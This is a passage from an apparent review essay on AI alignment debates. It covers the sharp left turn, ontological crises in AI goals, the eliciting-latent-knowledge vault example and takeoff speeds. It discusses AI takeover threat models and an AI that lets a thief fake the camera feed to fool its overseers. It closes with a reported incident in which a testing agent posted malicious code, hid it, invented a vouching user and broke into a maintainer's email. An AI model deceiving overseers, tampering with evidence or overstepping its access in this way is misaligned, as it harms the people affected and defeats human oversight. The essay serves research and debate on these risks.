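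OpenMind had also trained its systems not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. Soares expects that lesson to last, because wishful thinking interferes with any goal. The training to accept shutdown fails, because being shut down also interferes with a system's goals. He compares effective thinking to a well that systems slide into. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and learning some of them makes the rest easier to learn. But effective thinking can serve any goal, and he sees no similar well that pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. His main precedent is humans, who invented contraception even though evolution had selected them for having descendants.

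Soares's sharp left turn happens when an AI gains the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. This doesn't require the AI to improve its own design. He points out that humans got far ahead of other animals without understanding their own brains.

The argument about Alice requires only that goal-seeking comes before reliable avoidance of harm, with or without a sudden jump. If both develop slowly, developers will have some time to study what goes wrong in systems that noticeably seek goals but aren't yet powerful. A sharp left turn would remove most of that time. Karnofsky names the likelihood of such a turn as his other main disagreement with Soares, though he too expects AI to improve explosively fast by any normal standard.

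Soares says in advance that he won't be reassured by models that answer moral questions well, because he expects models to improve on such measures before the turn anyway. He concedes that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. This expectation also makes his theory hard to test in time to be useful.

Soares's overall view has not softened. He co-wrote a long statement of MIRI's position, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. *The Problem* argues that AI far more capable than people is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers build it with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely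 than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make brain-like AI safe, has a different account of what would change at a sharp left turn. In January 2025 he asked readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning. It requires ways to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without limit.

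Selecting good ideas is easiest when something outside the learner can judge them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, because the rules determined who had won each game. Lean can likewise check whether a formal proof is valid. But philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no such check, and people built most of mathematics without one. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and coherent, which improves with use. One of his examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who described himself as a clumsy learner compared with his quicker colleagues, but whose judgement of ideas let him rebuild the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

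Byrnes thinks a researcher who can run experiments still needs discernment to decide which experiment is worth doing and what the result means. He notes that some scientists have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

This is close to Deutsch's conjecture and criticism, but it also suggests why Byrnes is less optimistic about where criticism will lead. A mind that is wrong about physics finds out when its bridges fall down. As a mind learns, it also discovers new options and new ways of seeing things, and Byrnes knows of no comparable external check on whether what it then wants to do with them is good.

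Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the change from AI without open-ended autonomous learning to AI with it. In his view, this change had not begun by early 2025, and language models had improved over the previous six months only because people had given them new data and better training. Humans, by contrast, went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains. A person who realises a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and later textbooks leave it out, but a language model could build on its own conclusions only within a single session until its developers retrained it. Byrnes doubted that the change would happen overnight. He thought it might take a couple of years, and that people would probably waste them.

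Soares's account is a problem for the plan to have AI solve alignment. Developers can supervise current systems closely because people still supply much of the judgement. An AI that could replace alignment researchers would have to use its own judgement, so on this view it would arrive only after the change that makes alignment hard. Byrnes calls the plan a chicken-and-egg error.

When he wrote this, he noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since proved several. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) adds that many AI discoveries seem to have come from generic prompts that contained no expert knowledge of the problem, so people are supplying less of the direction than before. This doesn't show that the models now have discernment in every subject, or that they keep what they learn. In a September 2026 post listed in the forum index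 *AI-assisted alignment*, Byrnes argued that language models are especially good at mathematics and coding because of the text they learned from, not because answers in those fields are easy to verify. If he is right, giving other subjects an equivalent of Lean might not be enough to produce the same success.

Byrnes is also less sure than Soares that reflection leads to trouble. He considers the problem neither hopeless nor solved by default, and would want to know how a system came to learn autonomously before giving a firm opinion.

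### How much goal-seeking research needs

One of Karnofsky's two main replies to Soares is that avoiding obvious harm is a low bar. He asks only for an AI that avoids actions that would alarm any onlooker, not one with admirable values, and he thinks a realistic amount of training could achieve this.

A later reviewer of the exchange thought this reply depended on the imitation being inaccurate. The reviewer could imagine situations in which it would be right to build tiny robots that take over the world, although none had arisen yet. An accurate copy of the reviewer would build them in those situations, and a slightly inaccurate copy might misjudge whether it was in one. The reviewer feared that any imitation accurate enough to be useful might be too accurate to be safe. That seems too pessimistic, because employers already rely on people who would do terrible things in some extreme situation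 that hardly ever arises. Soares would answer that original research itself leads an AI into extreme situations, because it involves so much reflection.

Karnofsky also replies that research doesn't involve so much reflection. He can picture an AI that does excellent alignment research but is stupid in many ways and not particularly reflective, and he suspects this may be the more important of the two disagreements. The researcher who had spent weeks on the false result about distributions partly agrees, and thinks that giving up a failed approach is necessary but is a smaller part of research than Soares believes. The slow part, in this researcher's view, is finding useful, correct pieces of a theory among an enormous number of possibilities. Once a researcher has them, replacing the wrong parts is fairly quick. This difference affects what a model learns, because training most strengthens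 the abilities the model uses most. But one badly judged change of aims might still be enough to make a long project go wrong, and the same researcher still thought the plan to imitate Alice was "pretty doomed".

Another commenter pointed out that top scientists don't seem to do much soul-searching, or to go mad from it. Yet another doubted that a system with some instrumental goals would also have the worrying ones. A mathematician can keep options open by holding on to two approaches to a proof, or remove an obstacle by proving an awkward lemma, without having any reason to deceive the head of department. Soares's argument works only if the system treats its overseers as part of the problem it is solving. A system that aims to finish the project by any means would do so, but one that has learned only how to search for proofs might not.

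By 2026 AI was doing some of Alice's work. Anthropic reported in August that AI agents had found better ways than experienced researchers had to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. This supports Karnofsky's view to some extent, but the agents could measure how well each idea had worked, and Soares's argument is about the stage at which nobody knows what to measure. Leike (2026) says in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress on difficult tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he doubts that automating alignment research requires progress on such tasks.

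Training methods have moved in the direction that worried both men. Developers now use far more than ten rounds of reward, and much of that reward is for getting the right answer by whatever reasoning works, rather than for reasoning as a particular person would. Even if Karnofsky is right about imitation, imitation is no longer a good description of how these systems learn.

### Whether alignment reaches further than ability

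Soares claims that abilities generalize further than alignment. Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about. Few people could create a deadly new plague, but nearly everyone can say that it would be bad. Checking a mathematical proof is typically easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

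Millidge, an AI researcher, finds the same pattern in how developers train models. They often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, which can be a small addition to a large network that can already interpret the text. People often write about their values, so a language model learns them along with everything else. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can also assume it is bad and leave it alone. This caution has little downside, whereas an AI that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore.

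If this is right, an AI's understanding of what people want could stay ahead of its ability to act. But Soares doubts that a capable AI will be motivated by human values, not that it will understand them. Millidge acknowledges not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent, and adds that a powerful model trained on a weaker reward model's scores may find bad answers that score well.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent post by a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, explains why understanding may not be enough. Suppose that training accidentally teaches a model that logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. The model later uses a wrong logarithm to design a suspension bridge, the simulated bridge behaves badly in a storm, and the model traces the fault to this belief and stops relying on it. Now suppose that training has also taught the model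 to seem nice and to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this about itself, but the tendency doesn't make its designs fail, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants.

The post also argues that almost any training task makes a model more capable, even a task with bugs in it, while good values can lower the model's score. A model that cared about people as its makers hoped might stop to wonder whether its ten-millionth calculus problem was the best use of its time, and so score lower than a model that didn't care. This is a reason to expect alignment problems well before any sharp left turn, even in models that produce no new theories.

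Goodfire's researcher accepts that a model could want to have the values its trainers intend, and would then try to correct its own flaws. Developers would first have to instil that wish strongly enough to outweigh the model's other desires. That is still a much smaller task than instilling every human value correctly, and it comes close to the low bar Karnofsky had in mind. Soares expects the model to abandon even this wish on reflection, because accepting correction will sometimes require it to give up what it is trying to achieve.

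## How a new theory can change what an AI's goals mean

Soares expects trouble when an AI asks what it really wants, but trouble could also arise with an AI that never asks this. Developers state its goals using concepts that a new theory can replace. The AI might then keep its goal word for word and find that the words no longer refer to anything.

### Diamonds and carbon atoms

The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky chose diamonds because, unlike happiness and justice, they seem to have an exact physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

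A longer treatment of the problem, *ontology identification*, describes programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their AI's model of the world stores each atom as a number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To get the AI to make diamonds, the programmers write a goal that counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of 6s, so under the old rule there are no diamonds, whatever the AI does.

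A sensible chemist would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. But nobody has a general formula for reinterpreting old concepts this way, and an AI without one might behave strangely. If the programmers had allowed it to consider only theories in which atoms are basic, the simplest one that fits the evidence might be that a gigantic computer, made of basic atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer and ignore ours.

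Even the chemist's repair involves a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. A definition written before anyone knew about neutrons can't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, and once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how to value an animal with some of those parts.

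The AI could ask its programmers what its goal now means, unless it had also defined "programmer" in terms of atoms and could no longer identify them. The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the AI sees, since a new theory doesn't change the pictures from its camera. But then the AI's easiest way to succeed is to take over the camera and show it pictures of diamonds.

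### De Blanc's translation

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt at a general method for carrying an agent's goal over to a new model of the world. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new model in which its goal isn't defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and then learns quantum physics.

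His method applies to simple models with a fixed list of states. Each model gives the probability that an action will move the world from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent looks for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones, and a second map going back. To test a pair of maps, it translates a new state into the old model, lets the old model predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. It then measures how far this is from what the new model predicts directly. It does the same in the other direction and for the sensor readings, adds up all the mismatches, and picks the maps with the smallest total. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

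U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The best map his program found matched each end of the five-square corridor to the same end of the four-square one, and split the middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares (0.503 and 0.496). So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

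Splitting a new state between two old ones matters more when the old ones have different values. Suppose a hospital AI's old model has two states for a patient, dead (worth 0) and alive (worth 1). Its new model adds a third, in which a machine keeps the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. If the best map assigns half of this third state to each old one, its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The AI would then value two patients in this state as much as one who will recover, though nobody decided that it should. The method derives the ½ from how the state behaves but uses it as a measure of how much the state matters.

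In other cases no map fits well. Suppose an agent believes that a sealed machine has a bad setting (0) and a good one (1), and that pressing a button switches between them. It then learns from the machine's plans that there are three settings in a ring, and that each press moves the machine one step round. Two presses return the machine to its starting setting in the old model, but it takes three in the new one, so every map is partly wrong. Because the ring looks the same from each setting, rotating any map by one step also gives another that fits equally well. Giving all three settings the same value would avoid the tie, but some maps with unequal values fit better. Several maps therefore tie for the best fit but differ in which setting is good. De Blanc's program searches from random starting points, so the agent's new goal would depend on chance.

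The method still returns an answer here, because some total is always the smallest. A cautious designer could use the size of that total as a warning, and have the agent stop and ask when the fit is poor. This would catch the machine with three settings. It might not catch the hospital, where the fit could be quite good. (De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. He wanted to open the subject, not close it.)

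### When the best fit is the wrong one

The problem also arises for overseers who want to find out what information a model has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose pictures look good. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. The AI must have represented the tampering internally, or it couldn't have predicted the picture.

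The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the model, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The trainers can mark its answers only in cases simple enough for them to be sure. The reporter could learn to translate the AI's knowledge into human concepts, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Either kind of reporter would get full marks in the simple cases. In the hard ones, the second kind's answers would match what the overseers would have thought anyway. If the trainers make a mistake, training favours the second kind, because it makes the same mistake.

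Christiano and colleagues point out that de Blanc's method fails in the same way. If the diamond is gone but the camera shows a convincing fake, the old state that best reproduces everything a person would predict is "the diamond is safe". The method therefore maps the theft to that state, and a warning based on poor fit would not go off.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complicated reporters, because imitating a whole person should take more machinery than translating a few concepts. This works while the AI's model is small, but as the model grows, translation can become more complicated while the person being imitated stays the same. For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Tools that read a model's internal activity face a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide which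 reading is correct. All of this concerns questions with clear answers, and the report deliberately leaves aside hard cases like carbon-14.

### Whether different minds share concepts

All of this would be less worrying if any capable mind ended up with roughly our concepts. Alignment researchers call such concepts natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one can count on them. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a concept Λ that meets two conditions:

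- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone. Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in a container that has settled down. Either chunk is enough to measure it, and the chunks' detailed states are otherwise unrelated. If another agent makes the same predictions about the chunks, and its own concepts also explain everything the chunks have in common, then those concepts must contain enough information to determine the temperature, because the chunks share it. The proof also covers approximate cases, and it shows that, without further assumptions, only concepts that meet both conditions have this guarantee.

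This answers de Blanc's example well. A quantum theory of the gas may not include atoms as we imagined them, but it must contain temperature in some form. A scientist could use the same reasoning to check whether a concept is likely to remain in theories nobody has thought of yet.

But natural latents don't always exist, and it is far from clear that "person" or "consent" is one. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it, and in the vault example finding it is the hard part. Its conditions can also stop holding. If someone heats one end of the container, the two chunks have different temperatures and no single number describes the gas. An AI with a new theory may be able to put the world into states where a concept that used to work well no longer applies.

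Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether trained networks converge on shared concepts. That year, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they approach a single representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model represents each picture as a point in space, with similar pictures close together, and a language model does the same for the captions. For each picture, the test finds the ten nearest pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own caption, then counts how many of those pictures have their captions among the ten.

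*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran the test and found an overlap of 0.135 among about a thousand items, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. The two kinds of model still agreed on broad categories but arranged the details differently. Given a picture of a car, for example, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption naming the same make. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the fall to the test itself, because the ten nearest items among millions are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand. The larger set therefore makes the test stricter, but a goal may require agreement at that level of detail.

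Researchers also disagree about whether models converge on the larger arrangement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can look more alike by chance, and that correcting for this removes most of the apparent convergence, except in which items are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree on a network of links joining all the items, but much less on the distances between them. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the shared network mostly reflects the same local agreement. They also think Gröger, Wen and Brbić's correction may have removed some real convergence, and they regard the question of the larger arrangement as open.

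So models probably agree with each other, and to some extent with us, about what a typical diamond is. The evidence is weakest on fine distinctions, and an AI that optimizes hard for a goal will depend on those. These models also learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, so their shared concepts may come from us.

Models trained on physical data are a better test of that last point. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that the better ones represented matter more similarly. But on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that left out most of the information, so they agreed only because they were missing the same things.

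Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained small networks on problems in mechanics. Each network could build its theory from 172 possible terms. One network used 42 terms for a weight on a spring, which a textbook describes with one. As the networks saw more kinds of system, their theories tended to converge, though sometimes into separate groups. This suggests that more evidence narrows the choice of concepts, but it doesn't show what would happen with a concept outside the 172 terms.

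### Why people mostly cope

People have been through many such crises and have mostly kept their values. Physicists who learned that matter is nearly all empty space still used tables and loved their children. *Ontology identification* suggests this is because evolution gave us built-in ways of representing other people, and desires that attach to those representations. A new physical theory adds a lower level of description without removing the one we care about. Similarly, an engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing the alloy.

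An AI that kept its old concepts alongside the new ones could do the same. Language models seem likely to keep both, since they have learned how people used the word "diamond" before and after nuclear physics. Nobody gives them a goal that counts 6s. It is harder to know which concept training has tied a model's goals to, and whether it is "the diamond is safe" or "people think the diamond is safe".

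The human record also offers only limited reassurance. New theories have changed what people value; evolution, for example, changed how many people view animals. When ventilators kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working, doctors, lawyers and families argued for years about whether those patients were dead. That was a better process than giving them a value of ½, but it took time, and the people whose values were at stake took part. An AI might settle a similar question in the middle of a project without telling anyone. And when people reinterpret their values, the result doesn't have to match a designer's intentions, as an AI's would.

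### Crises without revolutions

None of these failures requires a great theory. De Blanc's agent, for example, only discovers one extra square in a corridor. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that an AI's goal may refer to a model of the world that the AI hasn't learned yet, so nobody knows the model when they write the goal. A more efficient way of storing facts about diamonds could break the link between the goal and the model, and *ontology identification* predicts that this will happen long before an AI discovers new physics.

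Christiano and colleagues doubt that a deep mismatch between an AI's physics and ours is likely. If one occurred, they think translating between the two would be relatively easy, because scientists are good at tracking how a new theory accounts for an old one. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which training produces useful methods of prediction that don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. On this view, good explanations from an AI would make oversight easier, and the main danger is that it will make predictions without them.

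That seems right for theories that an AI can state and people can follow. But while developers who know about neutrons can test in advance how an AI treats carbon-14, they can't write an equivalent test for a distinction that only the AI has drawn. The AI may have acted on that distinction before they hear of it. This gives some support to the oversight claim but very little to the discontinuity claim, since such distinctions may build up gradually. The timing of the learning also matters. If a model changes only when its developers retrain it, they can test it again before release, but a model that revises its concepts while it works could go through several small crises between tests.

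## The gradualist view: explaining improves by degrees

If an AI's concepts and abilities change a little at a time, people have a chance to notice what is going wrong. The main reason to expect a more abrupt change is that one seems to have happened already, in human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and their brains are still very similar, but only humans have worked out why there are seasons.

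### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky treats this as evidence about minds in general. He says chimps have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured early humans who could chip stone axes, carry water and outwit each other. It never selected for skill at physics, yet people with much the same brain later built nuclear reactors. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must have opened up a huge range of subjects at once. AI developers could come across a similar change.

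Yudkowsky adds that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. He expects AI that improves AI to have a similar critical point.

Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and now heads the Alignment Research Center. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to an older gradualist, the economist Robin Hanson.

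Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to do science. A chimp's success hardly depends on designing technology or passing on knowledge, so evolution could easily have missed simple improvements in those abilities. He thinks whatever a process selects for tends to improve smoothly, while other traits can change fast as a side effect. One reader compared this to a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research project and picks it up in weeks. The student's algebra would improve suddenly without a similar jump in their physics.

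AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step. If AI that does science is useful, they will want even a poor version and will sell it while they work on a better one. So Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come before any extremely capable one and to have its own large effect on the world.

Yudkowsky objects that 95 per cent of the ideas often produce far less than 95 per cent of the result. For example, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of its design and a tenth of its transactions. Still, language models have so far developed much as Christiano expected. Programmers were already paying for models that wrote faulty code years before any model could finish a day's programming unaided.

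### Whether understanding clicks

Deutsch thinks a mind can't be a universal explainer by degrees. Christiano could accept this and remain a gradualist. In his view, if universality is very useful, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first universal systems will be bad at most things. He thinks it is misleading to picture a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks until the AI can learn anything. In 2018 he suspected that researchers could already build a universal system, but that it would learn too slowly to be worth building.

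Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first general system will be weak, but doubts that it will stay weak. Its developers could run the same design with 100 times more computing power, and the system might already write code far better than any early human could. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long people would have to study a poor universal explainer, and less about whether one would come first.

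Christiano also argues that people usually go from a weak grasp of a subject to a good one by stages, rather than suddenly understanding it. If everything in the world were closely connected, a reader who understood a fifth of it might find almost every sentence on the internet confusing, until a little more knowledge made them all clear. He thinks knowledge is less interconnected than that.

The explanation for a single problem can come suddenly. Someone can puzzle over the tides for years and then see in a moment why there are two a day. But an ability to explain covers many problems, and the share for which a system suddenly finds an explanation could rise gradually from one in a thousand to one in ten.

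### Whether developers are so different from evolution

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines the chimp argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and finds Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. He asks why no other animal developed anything like language or teaching. Evolution may have missed them because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners can be deceived. But animals evolved other kinds of cooperation, perhaps starting among relatives, so it would be odd for evolution to have missed language and teaching.

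Culture may instead be almost useless to a species that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill reaches about ten learners, on average, before one gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it reaches about 20. Ngo considers this explanation about as likely as the first. If it is right, selecting for culture from the start might not have made the jump much smoother.

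He also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's mistakes. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. When researchers overlook an idea for years, computing power keeps growing, so the idea may produce a bigger jump when someone tries it. Developers also don't design a network's abilities directly. They reward results and see what develops, and they may end up rewarding whatever is easiest to measure and hoping other skills follow.

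This last point matters a lot for explanations because they are much harder to check automatically than proofs and programs. If explaining improves mainly as a side effect of training on proofs and programs, then by Christiano's own argument it could change quickly. But users want good explanations and rate them highly, so developers select for this ability more than evolution selected for the ability to do physics.

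Ngo gave Christiano's claim about evolution a 50 per cent chance of being right and his claim about developers 30 per cent. If the reply depends on both claims and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change, because he thinks these arguments are speculative and cover a small part of what determines the speed.

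### Pope on culture

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture explains humans' rapid progress without any sudden improvement in brains. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

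On this account, humans took off because they got around a bottleneck that AI developers never had. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training a billion models, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the design. The large model starts by learning from what humans have written.

AI has a smaller bottleneck of this kind, because a language model loses its conclusions when a session ends. A good way to combine the lessons of millions of sessions might work a little like the invention of culture. The gain would probably be much smaller than it was for humans, since a model already learns a great deal of science in training, while early humans inherited none through their genes. Pope's account also doesn't explain why humans could pass on so much more than chimps. The reason may be a small change in the brain, as Yudkowsky thinks.

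Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI could speed up research on AI, or collect the data it needs to learn a new subject. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, and thinks developers can study them in current systems first.

### Fifty steps in a row

Smooth progress can also look abrupt for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

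| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

The error rate per step falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next. But someone who tests only 50-step tasks will see a system that almost always fails become one that usually succeeds. They would have seen the improvement earlier with 5-step tasks and would not have seen it yet with 500-step tasks.

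How long the jump takes depends on how fast errors fall. For success on the 50-step task to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the error rate per step must drop from about 4.5 to 0.2 per cent, which is a little over four halvings. If the error rate halves every year, the jump takes more than four years. If it halves every month, overseers have about four months. The jump comes later for longer tasks but takes about as long.

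A single new skill can also cause a jump. If a system that gets 90 per cent of steps right learns to find and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, it becomes as reliable as one that gets 99 per cent right. Its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 to 60 per cent. This makes Deutsch's claim that universality requires error correction look more plausible, although the arithmetic shows no special point at which the system becomes universal.

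### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed many tasks, including some arithmetic, on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases involved two measures that give little or no credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the models improved smoothly with size.

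Later work suggests that scoring only partly explains sudden jumps in ability. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with few results in between, even on smooth measures. The chance of learning it rose gradually with model size. A company that trains its largest model only once can therefore see a sudden jump even when the underlying odds are changing smoothly.

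Also in 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a long series of simple additions, giving them a plan and all the facts they needed so that they only had to carry it out. Consistent with the table, small gains in accuracy on one step led to large gains in the length of task a model could finish. But the errors weren't independent. Models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, though models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem. Real systems can therefore do worse than p⁵⁰ when earlier mistakes lead to new ones, or better when they correct their mistakes.

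Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. For example, one false step makes a proof invalid. If a company's security depends on its AI failing somewhere in a 50-step plan to copy itself to outside computers, the company loses that protection as fast as the values in the middle column of the table rise.

A developer can get some warning by testing the steps of a task separately. This works for a cyberattack, where experts know roughly what the steps are, but nobody can write down the steps to a scientific theory that doesn't exist yet.

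How soon AI produces useful results also depends on how easily they can be checked. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one success. If a proof checker such as Lean can identify it, the system can prove theorems long before it is reliable. A theory that takes years to test can't be checked this way, because a laboratory can't investigate 1,000 candidates to find five good ones. So AI might produce important proofs well before important explanations, even if it were equally good at each step of both.

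### Why gradual progress can still be dangerous

Gradual progress can still be fast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

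Gradual does not mean safe, either. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

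He gave figures for the nearer future in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He thinks that without a slowdown there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and considerably higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down.

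These numbers are consistent with Christiano's gradualism. His main near-term worry is that AI is automating its own development, and Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has already greatly sped up this work at one company. A long series of small improvements can then fit into a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Each model might be only a little better than the one before, but its overseers might have days instead of years to understand it.

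Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger doesn't depend on a jump. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from their book's website, says their argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. They think possible thresholds are a reason to act early. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way, so anyone who waited for the halfway point would have had very little warning.

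Many people who are less worried accept that AI may soon match human thinkers. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that they expect AI to take much longer to transform the physical world. She proposes asking how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries and robotics AI would produce in each calendar year, once it could do all the intellectual work. This question is more useful to overseers than whether progress is continuous, because it bears on how much time they would have.

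### Learning from weaker systems

If abilities improve by degrees, many failures should appear first in systems too weak to do great damage. Christiano described one such failure in his lectures. Earlier in 2026, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the programming site GitHub to complete its task while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Field reports that the agent then hid what it had done, invented a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the project maintainer's email. Developers can now study this kind of deception, which was once only a prediction, and test remedies for it.

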